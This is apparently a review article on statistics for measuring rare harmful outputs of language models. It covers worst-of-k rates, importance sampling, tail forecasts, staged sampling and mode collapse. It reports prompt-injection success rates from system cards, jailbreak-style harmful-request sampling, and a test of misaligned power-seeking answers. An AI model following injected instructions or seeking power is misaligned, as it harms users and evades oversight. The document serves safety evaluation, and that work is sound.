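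For large k, the share of prompts still clean roughly follows a power law, a constant times k^(−α). Each tenfold increase in k multiplies that share by about 10^(−α), which is 0.63 when α is 0.2 and 0.95 when α is 0.02.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) set out to explain why earlier experiments had found power laws in averages over many prompts. For a single prompt with probability p of a hit on each sample, the chance of getting no hits in k samples is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows, much faster than a power law. They confirmed the exponential pattern on 128 mathematics problems, where a hit is a correct answer, and on 159 harmful requests.

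Prompts with very low failure rates slow the average. As k grows, the prompts that fail easily drop out of the clean group, and those that remain are less and less likely to fail. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of rates near zero behaves like p^(b−1). For a beta distribution, b is α. Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law, and its at-least-one rate rose faster than the other models'. Every request had produced a harmful answer within the sampling limit, so there were no prompts with very low rates to slow its average.

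Two curves can cross because their exponents differ. Suppose one model always fails on 3% of prompts and never on the rest, while another fails 1% of the time on every prompt. The first has three times the mean harm rate, but from k = 4 onwards it has the lower at-least-one rate. Feng and colleagues found a real crossing when they compared two ways of altering a set of harmful requests to GPT-4.1-mini. The one that produced fewer harmful answers at one attempt produced more by 15 attempts.

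### Predicting the curve beyond the samples

The power law also lets testers predict results at values of k too large to sample in practice. Suppose 30% of prompts have failed within 100 samples, leaving a clean share of 0.70, and the fitted α is 0.2. At 1,000 samples the clean share should be about 0.70 × 10^−0.2, or 0.44, so the predicted at-least-one rate is 0.56. Feng and colleagues tested this method by using 100 attempts per request to predict rates at 1,000. Their abstract gives an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. (Their introduction gives 1.25 for what appears to be the same test.) In simulations with 159 prompts, 50 samples per prompt gave estimates of α and β nearly as good as those from 1,000.

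Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, checked similar predictions against 10,000 real samples per prompt. The usual method was to plot the rates at small k on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line through them. The researchers say this fails because the points all come from the same samples and so are not independent, some points are much noisier than others, and the power law may not yet hold at small k. With a budget of 10,000 samples for the whole set of prompts, the beta-binomial fit came much closer to the true curve.

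They also propose spending the samples unevenly. A prompt with a harm rate of 25% and one with a harm rate of 75% will both almost certainly fail within 25 samples, so there is little point in telling them apart. For an estimator that simply puts observed rates into the formula, they show that the best number of samples for a prompt is proportional to

√(p(1 − p)^(2k−1))

This is largest at p = 1/(2k), or 2% when k is 25. Since the tester does not know p, the proposed procedure keeps sampling the prompts with the fewest failures so far. It gave large gains in simulations where a few prompts had much lower rates than the rest. On real data, Kazdan and colleagues found it hard to separate the benefit of uneven sampling from the benefit of the better model.

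A beta distribution cannot represent prompts that never fail. The worst-of-k failure rate it predicts always approaches 1 as k grows, so if a model is completely safe on some prompts, the prediction for a very large k will be too high. Findings also differ on whether the distribution needs a maximum harm rate. Schaeffer and colleagues could fit their data well only by adding one, because in many of their tests no prompt had a rate above 1% or 10%. Kazdan and colleagues, who include several of the same people, found that a maximum did not improve their predictions.

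All of these methods assume independent attempts, so they do not apply when each attempt uses the results of the one before. The fitted α and β describe only the tested prompts, and a different set would need a new fit.

### Ten thousand samples per request

Angell and colleagues measured the curve directly by sampling 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1 from each of five open-weight models, which anyone can download. This produced more than 15 million answers. The 313 requests came from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse, such as one for help writing an email to trick people out of their bank details. None of the requests were worded to get around the models' safety training.

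A small model trained for the task judged the answers. One answer that scored 0.75, just enough to count as harmful, warned that making a fake passport is illegal and then gave general steps for making one. The table shows the share of requests with a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues report figures at k = 100 for only three of the models, on a subset of 100 requests.

| Model | One greedy answer | At least one in 100 samples (subset) | At least one in 10,000 samples |
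|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | not given | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 11% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 17% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 5% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | not given | 17.9% |

Angell and colleagues put the increase from one greedy answer to 10,000 samples at 6 to 60 times. The 60-fold figure is Olmo's, and it is fragile because the greedy baseline of 0.3% is a single request out of 313. The comparison also changes both the decoding method and the number of answers, since greedy decoding is not a random draw at temperature 1. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Stochastic CHAOS* that evaluating without sampling underestimates rare, dangerous outputs, and these results fit that claim.

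The last two columns do come from the same kind of sampling, so comparing them tests whether all requests carry equal risk. If they did, Phi-4's 5% at 100 samples would imply that every request has about a 0.05% chance of producing a harmful answer each time it is sampled. In 10,000 samples, 99% of requests would then have produced at least one harmful answer, but only 27.1% did. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, equal risk would have put that share at practically 100%.

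Harmful answers are also spread across many requests. The share of requests that drew at least one from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 11% at 100 samples to 74.0% at 10,000, so most of these requests drew harmful answers too rarely to show up in 100 samples. The comparison is approximate because the 100-request subset may differ from the full set. That difference alone cannot explain such a large rise, but judge errors may account for some of it.

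Even so, these figures do not determine the mean harm rate. By the limits given above, Llama-3.1-8B's 11% at k = 100 is compatible with a mean between 0.12% and 11% on those 100 requests. The mean is still needed to know the total number of harmful answers as well as how many requests can produce one.

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on greedy answers. With 100 samples per request, Qwen gives a harmful answer to more of the requests, but Llama overtakes it after about 1,000. Qwen must therefore have more requests that it answers harmfully fairly often, while Llama has more that it answers harmfully very rarely. Qwen is riskier if each user asks a harmful question a few times, and Llama is riskier if someone can ask it thousands of times.

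The other models are in the same order in the first and last columns, with Llama-3.2-1B the worst and Olmo-3-7B the best in both. One greedy answer per request was enough to rank these models roughly correctly, but it did not show how many requests could produce harm.

The experiment covered single questions to fairly small models that do not reason before they answer. Rewording a request can change its harm rate by several orders of magnitude, so the percentages apply only to these exact wordings. Few testers could draw 10,000 samples per request, and Angell and colleagues drew theirs mainly to check importance sampling, a method that needs fewer.

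### When three samples are enough

*The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three samples per prompt for benchmarks. This is compatible with an experiment where 100 samples missed most of the risk, because the samples serve different purposes. The paper's December 2025 version tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

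The study treats the most common of the 20 labels as the correct label for the prompt. It then draws smaller sets of answers and checks how often their most common label is the same. The labels match 95.0% of the time with three answers, 96.3% with five and 97.8% with ten. Three samples are therefore usually enough to tell how a model typically responds to a prompt.

Rare harmful outputs do not change a model's most common response. Suppose a model refuses a request 98% of the time and complies the other 2%. The majority label from three samples will correctly be refusal 99.9% of the time, but 94% of the time none of the three samples will contain a harmful answer.

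The same thing can happen when harm is fairly common. In one of the study's examples, a request for a copyrighted passage drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones. The correct label for this request is refusal. If the true rate of full compliance is 15%, a user who asks 25 times has a 98% chance of getting the full passage at least once.

The study also counts prompts whose label changes at least once in the 20 answers, which is closer to a worst-of-k measure. The label changed on 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. Google's Gemma 3 12B had the fewest such prompts (18.4%), but it also refused least often (78.5% of the time). Qwen3 8B refused 92.5% of the time, but its label changed on 27.7% of prompts. This suggests that Gemma complies consistently with a particular set of requests, as model C does, while more of Qwen3's failures come from requests that it usually refuses.

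A later version of the study examines repeated asking for 454 pairs of a model and a prompt in which at least one of 20 answers fully complied. For half of these pairs, a user should expect to get full compliance within two attempts. However, this selection leaves out every prompt that produced no full compliance in 20 answers, which would include about two thirds of prompts with a harm rate of 2% and nearly all of those with a rate of one in 1,000.

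The 20 answers also contain less information than 20 independent draws. Five of them come from greedy decoding, and for 73.4% of prompts Llama 3.1 8B gave the same text all five times. Greedy answers can differ slightly because hardware rounding can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, as Joshi and colleagues explain. In the later version, three answers at temperature 1 matched the majority of five 94.8% of the time. The advice to take three samples therefore works reasonably well at that temperature, if the tester only wants the usual response.

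### Failure rates by number of attempts

Some developers now publish results for more than one value of k in their system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. In a comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts in one test and at 1 and 200 in others. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a single score, and neither Google nor Meta gives results by number of attempts.

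In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. The agent fails if it follows them. The system card passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5 a failure rate of 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. On the same test, Opus 4.8 had rates of 0.5% and 5.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time.

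The table compares these and two older results with the equal-risk limit, 1 − (1 − m)^k, where m is the one-attempt rate. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's report on that model's February 2026 system card. Only the rows for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 use the same test.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts, k | Reported rate within k attempts | Equal-risk limit |
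|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, using a computer, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | 100.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

At 10 or 15 attempts, the reported rates are about 70% to 90% of the limit, so the failures are not confined to a few weak points. At 100 and 200 attempts, the rates fall much further below the limit. Opus 4.5 still resisted in 37% of cases after 100 attempts, whereas equal risk across cases would have left less than 1% resisting. This gap would have been hard to predict from its results at 1 and 10 attempts.

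Opus 4.5's rates at 1 and 10 attempts would also have misled a tester who used the beta-binomial model. A beta distribution that matches them predicts about 85% at 100 attempts, far above the reported 63%. One possible reason is that some test cases never fail. Another is that the attempts were not independent, since an attacker can change the hidden text from one attempt to the next. An attacker who learns from unsuccessful attempts could exceed the equal-risk limit.

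The Opus 4.6 card also reports results by setting. For computer use, added safeguards reduced the chance that an attack succeeded within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. That is strong evidence against a high success rate, but if an attack worked once in 1,000 attempts on average, all 200 attempts would fail 82% of the time.

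## Estimating harms too rare for k samples to show

None of the 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in the restricted coding environment, and a short calculation shows how much a clean result like that proves. The 95% upper bound is the harm rate p at which the chance of n independent clean samples, (1 − p)^n, drops to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 200 attempts with no harmful output, the bound is 1.5%, if the attacker did not learn from one attempt to the next. The last column of the table gives the expected number of harmful outputs in a million queries if the true rate equals the bound.

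| Clean samples | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Harmful outputs per million queries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 113,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 14,900 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

At a harm rate of one in a million, a million queries produce one harmful output on average and have a 63% chance of producing at least one, as the first section showed. A tester needs 3 million clean samples to bring the upper bound on the harm rate down to one in a million. For the chance of even one harmful output in a million queries to be less than 5%, the harm rate must be below about one in 20 million, and showing that takes 58 million clean samples.

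The 95% means that if a tester used this method on many prompts, the bound would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. The probability that one particular prompt is safe also depends on how common bad prompts are. Under the Beta(0.02, 0.98) distribution from the previous section, a prompt with 25 clean samples has a 0.08% chance of failing on the next sample, far below the 11% bound. The bound also assumes that the scorer catches every harmful output. If the scorer misses half of them, the bound on the true rate doubles.

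To bound the average harm rate, it is better to add prompts than to add samples per prompt. Suppose a tester picks 1,000 prompts at random from real use, draws 25 samples for each and finds no harm. If every prompt has the same harm rate, the 25,000 clean samples put the upper bound at 0.012%. But if some prompts always fail and the rest never do, the 24 extra samples per prompt add no information, and the bound is 0.3%. A tester who doesn't know how the risk is distributed can therefore claim only the 0.3% bound. One clean sample from each of 25,000 randomly chosen prompts would support the 0.012% bound for any distribution.

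Even when sampling finds a few harmful outputs, the estimated rate is imprecise. If 10 of 10,000 samples are harmful, the estimate is one in 1,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.00048 to 0.0018, almost a fourfold range. (Angell and colleagues give this example but print the upper end as 0.00018, which must be a typo because it is below the estimate.) The relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of harmful outputs found, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 of them. At a harm rate of one in 10,000, finding that many takes about a million samples for a single prompt.

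### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gets more hits out of the same number of samples. Testers draw answers from a second model, the proposal, which they have made likelier to produce the harm than the target, the model under test. They then give each harmful answer a weight to correct for the switch. For a given prompt, the estimated harm rate of the target is

(1/n) × Σ [t(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

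where xᵢ is the i-th answer from the proposal, and t(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities that the target and the proposal give that answer. The last factor, h(xᵢ), is 1 if the judge finds the answer harmful and 0 if not. The estimate is unbiased.

Suppose the target gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the proposal once in 10, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times more likely under the proposal. In 500 samples from the proposal, the tester gets about 50 harmful answers, each with a weight of 0.001. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the target's true rate. The relative standard error is about 13%. Ordinary sampling would need about 560,000 samples to match that.

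Real savings are much smaller because the weights vary, and a few large ones can dominate the sum. The ideal proposal would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target. Every weight would then equal the target's harm rate, so a single sample would give the exact rate. Nobody can build such a proposal without already knowing what harmful answers the target gives and how often. Angell and colleagues instead tried a range of proposals on 10% of their requests and kept the one they estimated was closest to the ideal. Making a proposal too harmful worsens the estimates because its answers no longer resemble the target's.

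With 500 to 1,000 samples per request, the weighted estimates broadly matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But 10,000 ordinary samples are an imprecise benchmark for the rarest harms. At a harm rate of one in 10,000, they produce one harmful answer on average, and a single harmful answer is compatible with any rate from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The comparison also leaves out requests that drew no harmful answer in 10,000 samples. A request with a true rate of one in 100,000 is therefore included only if it produces a harmful answer, and then the benchmark overstates its rate at least tenfold. The agreement is good evidence that the weighted estimates are accurate for rates around one in 1,000, but weaker evidence for rates around one in 10,000.

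The method strictly requires shared support, meaning that the proposal must be able to give any answer the target can, though for the estimate itself only harmful answers matter. For example, a target might give dangerous instructions in English once in a million samples and in French once in 100,000, while the proposal gives them only in English. The estimate would then settle at one in a million, which is eleven times too low, and the samples would contain no sign of the error.

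Angell and colleagues can meet the condition by mixing some of the target's own probabilities into the proposal at every token. This makes every answer possible but may leave some extremely unlikely. If the proposal gave the French instructions once in 100 million samples, each would have a weight of 1,000. Nearly every test of 500 samples would miss them, and a test that caught one would estimate the harm rate at 2, which is impossible for a probability. The estimates would be correct on average over a huge number of tests, because the rare large overestimates would offset the many underestimates.

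Judge errors also distort the estimate more here. In the example with 500 samples, an ordinary refusal has a weight of about 1.1, so if the judge wrongly flags one, the estimate rises by 0.0022, which is 22 times the true rate.

The same team also estimated how often two models flatter users or make up facts, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each fault. Weighted sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

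Some of the estimates are too small to check by ordinary sampling. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated harm rate of Microsoft's Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. Another model, Grok-3, rewrote the request 25 times without trying to get around Phi-4's safety training, and the worst version had an estimated rate of 1.5 in 1,000, which ordinary sampling can check. The first estimate may be so low only because the proposal rarely produced the kind of harmful answer that Phi-4 would give. Such an error would hardly matter in practice, because a user who rephrases the request could face the higher rate.

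Importance sampling needs the probability of each answer under both the model being tested and the model that generated the answer, so outside testers can't use it on a model that returns only text. Testers who have access to these probabilities must compute them at the decoding settings that users get, since top-p sampling sets some of them to zero.

A tester with access to both models could instead build a series of blends between them, measure the harm rate in the blends where harm is common, and extrapolate the trend to the target. This avoids the weights, but it assumes that the trend continues through the blends where harm is too rare to measure. It would also miss any harm that the target produces but the less safe model does not.

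### Rare outputs from random prompts

Angell and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and study the randomness of the answers. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) instead draws random inputs from a defined distribution, such as strings of random English words, and estimates how often a model using greedy decoding would choose one particular token.

The models were small, with one, two or four layers, so Wu and Hilton could find the true token probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model. With that budget, ordinary sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

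They tested two kinds of method, importance sampling and activation extrapolation. Importance sampling draws inputs that are more likely to produce the token, then reweights the results. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the numbers inside the model and estimates the probability from its tail, so it works even when the rare output never appears in the samples. The better of the two extrapolation methods splits the model's last internal state into two parts, assumes that they vary independently, and pairs every observed first part with every observed second part. This turns 65,000 samples into as many as 4.3 billion artificial ones.

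Importance sampling did best, followed by the pairing method. A simple bell-curve fit was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates using a curve fitted to other tokens whose probabilities were known. A tester estimating a real rare harm would have no known probabilities to fit such a curve to, so the raw estimates would be less accurate than these results suggest.

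Wu and Hilton think extrapolation could still be useful, because importance sampling fails if no search can find an example of the harm. They compare this to a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate if one treats the function as random. It is unknown whether harmful behavior in a language model can be that hard to find. Wu and Hilton tested only single tokens, which a developer could block, while the harms that worry testers usually involve whole passages or a series of actions.

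### Forecasting the worst prompt

A product with millions of users will receive prompts that no tester thought of, and some will have a much higher harm rate than any in the test set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how high the worst one will be. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. Their forecast goes from m tested prompts to n future ones in five steps:

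1. Measure the harm rate p of each of the m prompts.
2. Convert each rate to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the m prompts reaches each one. The highest has a share of 1/m, the second highest 2/m, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score there back to a harm rate.

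As a made-up example of what the straight line implies, suppose the highest harm rate is 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method predicts that it will shrink by a third again with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the highest rate should be about one in 460 among 10,000 prompts and one in 60 among 100,000.

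The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the far tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which makes the line in step 4 straight.

They tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 10 chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each. Forecasts used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest harm rate among up to 90,000, with a longer range for the overall risk. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

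| What they forecast | Error of the top-ten method | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest harm rate among n prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with a harm rate above a set level | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output from n prompts, one answer each (from 1,000 tested) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, yet 72% of the forecasts of the highest rate were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives only a more favourable figure: 86% within a factor of ten for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts are usually about right but occasionally very wrong, and they come with no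 margin of error to help readers tell which.

The top-ten method underestimated the highest rate 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. A developer who relied on the top-ten method would be too cautious more often than too relaxed.

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured harm indirectly, as the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the dangerous fact. This probability takes a single run of the model to compute, but it excludes answers that state the same fact in other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 answers per request, or 500 where harm was rare, and checked for a keyword. Their forecasts of the highest rate had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, and were right 75% of the time about whether that rate would exceed one half.

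This test is closer to real use, but its benchmark is too high because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually inflated by chance. If 10,000 prompts all had a harm rate of 2% and a tester drew 100 answers for each, the highest observed rate would be about 9%.

Another experiment used multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as a bid for more power. The forecast predicted the highest probability of that answer across system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model. Its average error was 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline. But forecasts are mainly useful when the test prompts have not already brought out the behavior, and in those cases its advantage was smaller, with an average error of 0.14 against 0.18.

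Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts over at most about a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. They suggest that their method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase. They also drew the test prompts and the future prompts from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask over time and attackers adapt when their attempts fail. Angell and colleagues checked a similar forecast on a held-out 30% of 7,725 rewrites of 309 requests. The forecast was accurate, but because the rewrites were split at random, nearly every request had versions in both sets, so the held-out prompts were new only in wording.

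### Estimating the shape of a tail

Extreme value theory can also describe how heavy a tail is, meaning how slowly scores become rarer as they get very high. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) asked whether tail heaviness helps distinguish models that have the same average toxicity and the same average over their worst tenth of outputs. He did not test the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, who extrapolate the harm rates of prompts and check the result against further prompts. He compared models by the toxicity scores of single outputs, one per prompt, so his results also don't show what repeated sampling of one prompt would find.

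The usual method keeps only the scores above a high threshold and fits a curve to the amounts by which they exceed it. The chance of an excess greater than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ, the tail index, sets the shape. At ξ = 0 the curve becomes an ordinary exponential, a positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative one gives a tail that stops at a fixed limit. With σ = 1, an excess above 9 has a probability of 10% if ξ is 1 and about 0.01% if ξ is 0.

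Before the main runs, Zhou set the conditions for counting a difference in ξ between two models. The models had to have nearly equal means and tail averages, enough scores above the threshold, and curves that fitted the data. The estimates of ξ also had to stay stable when the threshold moved slightly. The difference had to exceed 0.10, and the confidence intervals could not overlap.

A pilot showed why the number of scores matters. Zhou ran Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 RealToxicityPrompts openings, with and without random noise in the model's input. The tail index was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, a difference of 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The pilot had left only 100 scores above the threshold, too few to estimate the difference with a standard error below about 0.26. Zhou argues that a naive analyst would have published the pilot result. However, a careful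 reader could have seen that the pilot's confidence intervals overlapped widely. The test of fit did not reveal the problem, since every pilot curve passed.

Zhou's formula for the required sample is roughly 15.7(1 + ξ)²/Δ² scores above the threshold for each model, where Δ is the smallest difference in ξ that the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting with a simple significance test. For Δ = 0.10 and ξ near zero, that is 1,570 scores, or about 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile. With that sample, Zhou's own stricter rule would detect a true difference of 0.10 only 46% of the time.

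A second problem came from the toxicity scorer, Detoxify, which returns a probability between 0 and 1. A positive tail index implies that scores can grow without limit, which is impossible for scores capped at 1. Yet with the threshold at the 95th percentile, the estimated tail index for the four tested models ranged from 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails. Moving the threshold to the 99th percentile changed Mistral-Nemo's estimate from 1.2 to −1.0.

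Detoxify saturates, giving nearly the same score to any clearly toxic text. A death threat in a story, a football fan's rant and a quarrel on a bus, all written by Mistral-Nemo, scored between 0.995 and 0.998. Zhou replaced each score s with its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. A score of 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. The curves then fitted at the 99th percentile, with tail indices between −0.18 and 0, so the tails were no longer heavy.

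Saturation also affects worst-of-k sampling. If the worst of 25 outputs scores 0.99 for most prompts, expected maximum toxicity can barely separate a bad model from a worse one. The logit keeps scores in the same order, so the worst output for each prompt stays the same, but it spreads out the top scores before the tester averages them over prompts. It cannot recover differences in severity that the scorer missed, so the quarrel still scores higher than the death threat.

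Even after the transform, a chance choice of threshold could have produced a finding. Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds. At the 97th percentile, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139 and met every requirement except stability. No pair met the requirements at the other four thresholds.

The final comparison, at the 99th percentile, found no pair of models that differed in tail shape alone. But only Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B were similar enough in mean and tail average for a fair comparison, and their difference of 0.095 fell just short of 0.10. At that percentile, 30,000 prompts leave about 300 scores, fewer than the 500 that Zhou's own rules require. He also chose the logit scale and this threshold after seeing the earlier results. The study gives good reasons to distrust a claimed difference in tail shape, but it had little chance of detecting a real one.

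Jones and colleagues assume a shape instead of estimating ξ, so Zhou's sample sizes do not apply to their forecasts. Zhou's warning about small samples may still apply, since the forecasts rest on ten data points. If the assumed shape is wrong, ten points are too few to reveal it, and the error grows with the length of the forecast.

### Staged sampling over a defined set of prompts

Importance sampling requires access to the model's probabilities, and forecasting requires extrapolating beyond the data. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called RareTrap that avoids both requirements. It approaches the rare event in stages and needs only the model's replies. RareTrap measures how often prompts drawn at random from a fixed source lead to an extreme answer.

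The random source starts with 200 numbers from a normal distribution. A fixed formula turns them into a string of 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small helper model. The open-weight models used greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the prompts.

Eshra and colleagues studied two faults that waste computing power: answers of at least 20,000 tokens, and degenerate repetition, where a model keeps repeating the same phrases. They calculated the shares of two-, three- and four-token sequences in an answer that were distinct, and scored repetition as 1 minus the product of the three shares. They counted a score of 0.99 or more as a failure.

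The staged method is easiest to follow in one of their tests, on the length of answers from OLMo-3-7B:

1. They drew 1,000 random prompts. The longest 10% of the answers had at least 479 tokens.
2. Starting from the 100 prompts behind those answers, they made small random changes to the underlying numbers and kept a change only if the new answer also reached 479 tokens. This brought the set back to 1,000 prompts. The longest 10% of the answers now had at least 992 tokens.
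3. They repeated the process from the new top 100. In this third set, 38.5% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens.

The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or 0.00385. Each stage estimates the probability of a fairly common event, and multiplying these estimates gives the estimate for the rare one. The whole test used 2,800 answers, because each later stage reuses 100 answers from the one before.

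Staged sampling has only a small advantage in this test, because at a probability of 0.00385, 2,800 ordinary samples would include about 11 answers of that length, enough for a rough estimate. It is more useful for rarer events. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the estimated probability of passing 6,000 tokens was 0.00023, from 3,700 answers. The same number of ordinary samples would include fewer than one such answer on average. According to the abstract, RareTrap can work with as few as 200 answers, but in those cases at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts had already failed, so ordinary sampling was enough.

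Eshra and colleagues compared four of their estimates with ordinary sampling and found close agreement. They claim accuracy only within the range those checks covered, and they warn that ties, such as several answers of exactly the same length, can bias the estimate. The method's definition also assumes a fixed answer for each prompt, but the commercial models sampled their answers at random, so the same prompt could give a short answer one time and a long one the next.

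The source of the prompts can affect the estimate as much as the model does. The table gives the estimated probability that an answer is at least 20,000 tokens long, for prompts from the model's own vocabulary and for prompts from the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model.

| Model | Prompts from its own vocabulary | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
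| Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.55 | 0.009 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.018 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.019 | 0.090 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.003 | 0.004 |

Nemotron appears almost 30 times as prone to endless answers as Mistral with the first kind of prompt, but only a tenth as prone with the second. Comparisons between models are therefore fair only within the second column, where all the models received prompts from the same source. Even there, the figures measure how models respond to odd strings of tokens. Phi-4-reasoning failed on all of its first 200 prompts from each source, and it would be unusable if ordinary questions had the same effect. Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities are controlled measures for comparison and do not estimate how often the faults occur in real use.

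By contrast, Eshra and colleagues describe OpenAI's deployment simulation (2026) as estimating how often a model misbehaves on prompts like those it will receive in deployment, so its rates relate directly to real use. But it samples directly, so it can't precisely estimate the rates of very rare behaviors, for the reason given at the start of this section. If 100,000 simulated conversations contained no harmful outputs, the upper bound on the harm rate would be 0.003%, which still allows 30,000 harmful outputs in a billion conversations.

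Staged sampling could in principle lower that bound if it worked on realistic conversations. It would have to make small changes to a conversation while tracking how likely real users are to have the new version. This is possible with RareTrap because its prompts come from a formula with known probabilities, but no such formula exists for what people type.

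## Mode collapse and what produces it

The invented model D, which returns one fixed text for each prompt, would pass every test of rare harm described so far, because its only fault is a lack of variety. Real models can come close to repeating a single answer. When Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (*Sampling More, Getting Less*, 2026) repeatedly asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to name a random city in the world, most of its answers were Valparaíso, Chile.

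A mode is a peak in a probability distribution. Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few answers even though many would be acceptable. Bajaj points out that scoring the quality of each output separately cannot reveal mode collapse, because each output of a collapsed model may be excellent.

Researchers first used the term "mode collapse" for image generators. In a generative adversarial network, one network makes images while a second is trained to tell them from real ones. The first network can succeed by making only a few convincing kinds of image, such as the same handful of faces. The earliest source that *Verbalized Sampling* cites for mode collapse in language models is a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly.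 *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that they found this training reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts.

### What does not count as mode collapse

A low temperature also makes answers similar, but temperature is a decoding setting that a tester can change. Mode collapse is in the probabilities the model computes before sampling, so a fair comparison of two models uses the same decoding settings for both.

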